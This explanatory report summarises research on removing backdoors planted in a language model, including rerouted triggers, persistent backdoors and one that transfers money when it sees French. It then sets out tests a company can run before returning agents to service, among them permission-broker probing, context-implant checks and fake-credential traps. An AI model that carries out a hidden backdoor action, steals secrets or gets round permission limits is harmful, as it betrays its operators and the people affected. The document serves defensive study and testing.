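Rerouting can be dangerous because the original trigger may now cause the second backdoor's action. This happened in at least half of trials for 8 of the 19 rerouted backdoors. A defender who tested only for the original action would have concluded that these models were repaired. When both triggers came from the same family, the original backdoor never persisted, although it was sometimes rerouted. This finding is hard to use because a defender who doesn't know the trigger may not know its family either.

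The last stage of training removed most of what remained of the original backdoor. Huang and colleagues used two versions of this stage. In one, the model learned to do the user's task without mentioning the second trigger, and the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, the model learned to report the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. In a disproportionate number of these 40 runs, the original backdoor had not persisted through the previous stage, so the last stage probably looks more effective than it is.

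A rate below 5% is also not zero. The three task groups had only 16, 26 and 40 tasks. By the zero-event formula, a backdoor that never activated in 40 trials could still have a success rate of about 7%, or about 17% if it never activated in 16 trials.

Models sometimes still recognized the trigger after training had stopped the harmful action. Huang and colleagues examined one repaired model with a method that shows which words each layer's activity makes more likely. The model answered normally when the original trigger appeared, but words connected with the trigger were still among the ten that some intermediate layers promoted most strongly.

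Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. When the researchers planted two to four together, installing another one erased only 36% of them, compared with 56% of single backdoors. Training the model to ignore the new trigger then brought the original backdoors' success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. Even a defender who knew one of the original triggers and trained the model to ignore it removed the other backdoors in only 52 of 60 cases. In one model, a backdoor that transferred money in response to French still worked every time after the researchers removed the one triggered by an internet address.

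The source of the poisoned examples also affected whether a backdoor survived. Huang and colleagues retrained five backdoors that had persisted, this time using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but installing a second backdoor erased four of the five. A high initial success rate therefore doesn't show how hard a backdoor will be to remove.

The study covers one small model in one test environment. Its backdoors made the model write a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before acting, so that the researchers could measure whether it recognized the trigger separately from whether it acted. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase, and leaving it out might change how easily one backdoor overwrites another. Decontamination looks useful when no trusted replacement exists, but the company has a reference model and should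 use it. If the company tries decontamination anyway, it should do so in isolation, because the second backdoor can do real harm until the last stage removes it.

### Tests to repeat before returning to service

The company should first replay the incident on both the old system and the repaired one, using harmless tools. The replay should include the original trigger and anything else that contributed, such as the date or messages from peers. As in the swap test, a clean result from the repaired system counts only if the old system misbehaves again. If it does, about 300 independent runs of the repaired system with no harmful action would show with 95% confidence that it acts harmfully in less than 1% of such runs.

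It should then repeat the agent-by-condition tests, with near misses and changed permissions, on all six agents, including those that never misbehaved. If the company trained the backdoor out instead of replacing the weights, the tests should count every harmful action, since the original trigger may now cause a different one. The company should also rerun the paired test of clean behaviour, with the same margin, to check that the repair hasn't made the agents worse at their jobs.

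A context implant can return even if the first test finds nothing. Matsuoka recommends testing across restarts, memory summaries, synchronisation between agents and restored backups. The company should replay the triggering ticket after each of these events and search the final prompt for the old instruction. If the instruction reappears after synchronisation, some agent or store still has a copy.

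The permission limits need a separate test, because when a model refuses a harmful request, the broker's ability to block it goes untested. The company can replace the model with a simple script that proposes forbidden calls to harmless stand-ins. The script should try every path to the same action, including direct commands, other tools, automatic retries and background tasks. The testers should know how the defences work and try to get around them. Matsuoka cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to twelve published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success was originally reported as near zero for many of those defences.

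If the system passes, the company can restore permissions in stages. The agents might start with read-only access, then write code in a sandbox, then contact approved servers and exchange messages, and finally publish releases. Fake credentials planted in the sandbox can reveal an agent that still looks for secrets to steal. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises comparing the weights with their declared original before deployment and after every update. A new version of the model should therefore go through the tests before any agent uses it.
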